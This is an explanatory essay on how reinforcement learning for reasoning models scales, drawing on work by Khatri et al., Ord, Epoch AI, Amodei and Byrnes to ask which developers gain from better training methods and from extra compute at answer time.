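Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts with a model that has already trained on text. Developers usually train it first on worked examples, so that it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Then they repeat four steps:

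1. The model writes several separate attempts at a problem.
2. A checker marks each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the average mark of the group from each attempt's mark.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The largest public study of how reinforcement learning scales, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used 16 attempts per problem. If four of the 16 are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

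Here the model writes the text it learns from, which weakens the fixed-data premise. The supply of web pages doesn't directly limit how many attempts the model can make, so a developer can use extra compute to generate new training material. Khatri and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, which the model attempted repeatedly.

But the model learns very little from each attempt. An attempt can be thousands of tokens long, and marking it right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation this way as it does from predicting text.

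### Tasks, checkers and the starting model

The model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts are right or all are wrong, because every score then equals the average. As the model improves, it solves more of its problems every time and can no longer learn from them. Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A developer who wants to continue training needs harder problems, so suitable problems become scarce, much as text was.

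Very hard problems are of little use for training a weak model. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is 99% when p is 25%, 15% when p is 1% and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. In the last case, the model would use nearly all of its compute on groups with no successes, from which it would learn nothing.

Experiments also show that the starting model matters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to one billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them on examples of reasoning written as possible continuations of a game. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only when it found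 every move.

A model's loss on human games before reinforcement learning predicted how well it solved puzzles afterwards. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the slope of that improvement rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text followed the same pattern.

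If this holds for larger models, more efficient pretraining steepens the curve of performance against reinforcement learning compute. A method that lets everyone pretrain on more text would then most help developers who can also pay for a lot of reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning in a 20-million-parameter chess model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

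Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. In the chess experiments, it clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. For the larger models, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed hardly changed and sometimes fell, and more pretraining often improved it more than reinforcement learning did. This looks like a gain in reliability, but on hard puzzles Shen and colleagues also found that the model learned correct moves it had almost never chosen before, along with some wrong ones. To the extent that reliability is the main effect, pretraining continues to limit what a model can do, so the old curve still matters.

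The third limit is that some answers are hard to check automatically. A program can check a number or run a piece of code, but it can't easily judge a short story. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts by more than five percentage points on most benchmarks, but by almost nothing on a test of creative writing and one that asks where a photograph was taken. They also warn that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, so benchmark results probably overstate how widely reasoning helps. Companies are working on tasks that are harder to check, and Ho and Berg expect the benefits to spread unevenly.

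### Speed and ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe progress in reinforcement learning, for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves, R₀ is the share at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

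Each way a new method can change the old curve has a counterpart here. A compute multiplier of m divides C_mid by m and moves the curve sideways. A larger B makes the curve steeper, and a higher A corresponds to a lower floor on loss.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, to test which choices affect which part of the curve. Software that kept the chips busier mainly helped the model reach about the same performance ceiling sooner. But using more precise numbers for the calculations in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some changes to the training objective also raised it by a large margin.

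The distinction affects who gains. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical developers with the same model and problems. In this example, the model solves 30% of the problems at the start, and B is 2. The old ceiling is 52% and the higher ceiling is 61%, as in the precision experiment.

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Old method | Three times the speed, same ceiling | Same speed, higher ceiling |
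|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31.8% | 39.8% | 32.6% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 51.8% | 52.0% | 60.7% |

Even within one paradigm, better algorithms can favour developers with either the least compute or the most. The faster method adds 8 points for the developer with the least compute and almost nothing for the one with the most, while raising the ceiling does the reverse.

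It can be hard to tell whether an improvement raises the ceiling or only the speed of approaching it, because a choice that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may do little for a good one. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. The reversals barely moved the ceiling and mostly affected speed. In the combined recipe, even the precision change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped a larger one.

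Small runs can also mislead. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt, instead of 14,000, slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. A developer who saw only the early part of these runs would have chosen the option with the lower ceiling. Extrapolating from a fitted curve reduces this problem, at least for stable training recipes. For the longest ScaleRL run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

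With an exponent near 2, as in one of the fits for ScaleRL, the curve flattens quickly. Ten times the compute needed for half the possible gain already achieves 99% of it, whereas ten times the compute on the pretraining curve removes 30% of the excess loss. Once the reinforcement-learning curve flattens, a developer has to raise the ceiling, for instance with harder problems or a larger model. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, which is another advantage for developers who can afford more pretraining.

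Later work suggests that reinforcement learning may become as predictable as pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in training compute.

### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

Ord is much more pessimistic about the returns, based on charts that OpenAI published for o1 and its successor o3. In the o1 charts, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Because the line for training is half as steep, matching the gain from 100 times the thinking would take 10,000 times the training. The o3 chart fits this, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% when training increased 10,000-fold.

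Ord then compares this with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He cites estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used for answering. If it takes a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match a tenfold increase in answering compute, then matching one of those steps would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

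This chain of estimates could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and that the slopes come from only a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small share of the cost. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which were at much smaller scales than o1 or o3, the ScaleRL curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used earlier method.

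The public experiments and OpenAI's charts show different kinds of curve. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times the compute, whereas Ord's rule gives 10,000 times for a rise from 20% to 80% on a test. Part of the reason may be that the public curve levels off at the limit of one model on one set of problems, while a company can keep adding problems and letting attempts run longer. Neither figure is a safe basis for forecasting the gain from another billion dollars of spending.

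### Amodei's crossover point

In January 2025, Amodei argued that AI had reached an unusual "crossover point". Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was spending little on it, and raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

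If every tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, as in Amodei's coding example, then going from $0.1 million to $1 million adds as many points as going from $100 million to $1 billion, at a thousandth of the cost. Developers stay level while they spend similar amounts, and one pulls ahead when only it can afford the next tenfold increase. Smaller developers can keep up early on because nobody has spent much yet, but the shape of the curve gives them no other advantage.

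The table shows what each tenfold increase does to the whole training bill. It extends an example from Ord.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09x |
| From 10% to 100% | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8x |
| From 100% to 1,000% | From 2 to 11 | 5.5x |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | From 11 to 101 | 9.2x |

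DeepSeek's R1, released the same month as Amodei's essay, falls in the cheap part of this table. R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute according to Khatri and colleagues. At the roughly $2 per GPU-hour implied by the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, that is about $200,000. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning. Both sums are small compared with the $6 million for V3.

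Spending then rose about as fast as Amodei predicted. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. These comparisons are approximate because companies disclose little. A high score is also a poor guide to how much compute went into reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out, because training on worked examples can account for much of a reasoning model's ability.

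The other half of Amodei's prediction, that only the biggest spenders would still be able to make good reasoning models, has done less well so far. Open models stayed only a few months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index, rather than falling well behind. Followers could train on the leaders' outputs, and some are large companies that may have raised their own spending. Amodei could still be right about developers who can neither train on those outputs nor spend more.

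The leaders also gained from the new curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The first of them, o1-preview, came out five months after the estimated date of the change, so something else may have contributed, or that date may be slightly early. Still, the faster growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that new methods do nothing for the leaders.

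### A second budget, for answers

A developer pays to train a model once, but someone has to pay for the computation behind every answer. Reasoning models made this second expense much larger. Ho and Berg report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning on its extended thinking multiplied the number by another 10 to 20.

They estimate that reasoning improved performance by as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute would, with estimates ranging from 1x to 100x, while probably adding less than 20% to training compute. In the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking seem to have contributed about equally, whereas Ord credits longer thinking with most of the gain in early reasoning models. The even split may overstate training's share, since the newer Claude already wrote longer answers with extended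 thinking turned off. The split also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

People can make up for a weaker model by using more compute at answer time. Suppose a model was trained with a hundredth of the leading model's compute. With the usual split between parameters and training text, it has about a tenth of the parameters, so an answer of the same length costs a tenth as much, say 0.1 cents instead of 1 cent. By the estimates Ord cites, it would need about 1,000 times its normal answer-time compute to match the leading model, so each answer would cost $1.

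A scientist with a hundred hard questions would pay $100 instead of $1 and might not mind. A company with a million questions a day would pay $1 million a day instead of $10,000, and would do better to use the larger model. Extra thinking therefore widens access most for people with a few valuable questions, while training a larger model makes more sense for anyone who serves a large market.

This exchange has limits. In many cases, scores stop rising beyond a certain amount of answer-time compute. Epoch AI adds that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of answer-time compute. A user with a weak model can't get those abilities by waiting longer for an answer.

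The price of a given ability also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to match that score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given ability generally falls 5x to 10x a year. At 10x a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The true fall may be slower, because benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

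The best performance goes first to those who can pay for long answers from the most expensive models, and others get it a year or two later. Methods that make models cheaper to run reduce the cost of both answering questions and training with reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of having the model write attempts at tasks.

### A learner that needs as little data as a person

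Someone who listened to 150 words a minute through every waking hour for twenty years would hear about a billion words. Chinchilla trained on more than a thousand times as many tokens. A method that closed this gap would be a very large exception to the fixed-data premise.

If learning as efficiently as a person only multiplied the effective amount of data, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues would still apply. Learning a thousand times as much from each token would lower the minimum loss achievable with a trillion tokens from 1.87 to about 1.72, close to the limit set by the unpredictability of the text itself. But a person doesn't seem to be a better text predictor of the same kind, so the curve for a learner like that might look completely different.

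The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a method of this kind exists and could put great capability within reach of a small group. He considers the human cortex a mostly uniform learning algorithm that begins with random settings. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet it produced farming, science and rockets. He infers that there is a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm that is much more powerful than current ones. He thinks language models lack it because they get most of their power from imitating human text.

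Byrnes guesses that training a system with human-level ability from scratch would take about one gaming GPU and a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could use it. He also expects that going from the first impressive results to a system far beyond human ability would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Whoever was already working on the method could then build that system before larger companies noticed. If he is right, tracking the world's largest data centres would do little to control who builds such systems.

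The cortex is decent evidence that learning can be much more data-efficient. It is weaker evidence about how hard the method is to find, or how much compute an artificial version would take. Byrnes says his hardware estimate rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that several alternatives to the Transformer match its performance without clearly beating it, which suggests they all face the same bottleneck. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could come from the general approach these designs share, and that a brain-like method might avoid it.

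The main reply about who would benefit is that large developers would scale the same method. If the method kept improving with more compute, a company with a thousand times the hardware could train a more capable version or run a thousand copies. Byrnes compares his learner to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and suggests that going from skilled human play to far beyond it took very little extra work. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that this step in Go, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, would take 30 to 300 times the compute. It predicts lower returns for AI in general, at about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same gain would take almost 40,000 times the compute.

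A small group would keep its advantage only if it found the method first, kept it secret, and needed little further compute or time. Byrnes finds all of this plausible because he thinks the last stage would be very short. Even a modest need for further compute would favour a company that already had the hardware, provided it learned of the method in time.

Whether the first version is efficient also matters. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives reasons for expecting low requirements, but also discusses the opposing view that the earliest human-level systems will barely reach that level on the world's biggest clusters. In that case, large developers would have such systems first, and small groups would get them only after further efficiency gains. The low-compute version that Byrnes describes might still arrive, but the largest developers would have had time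 to build something better with the same ideas.
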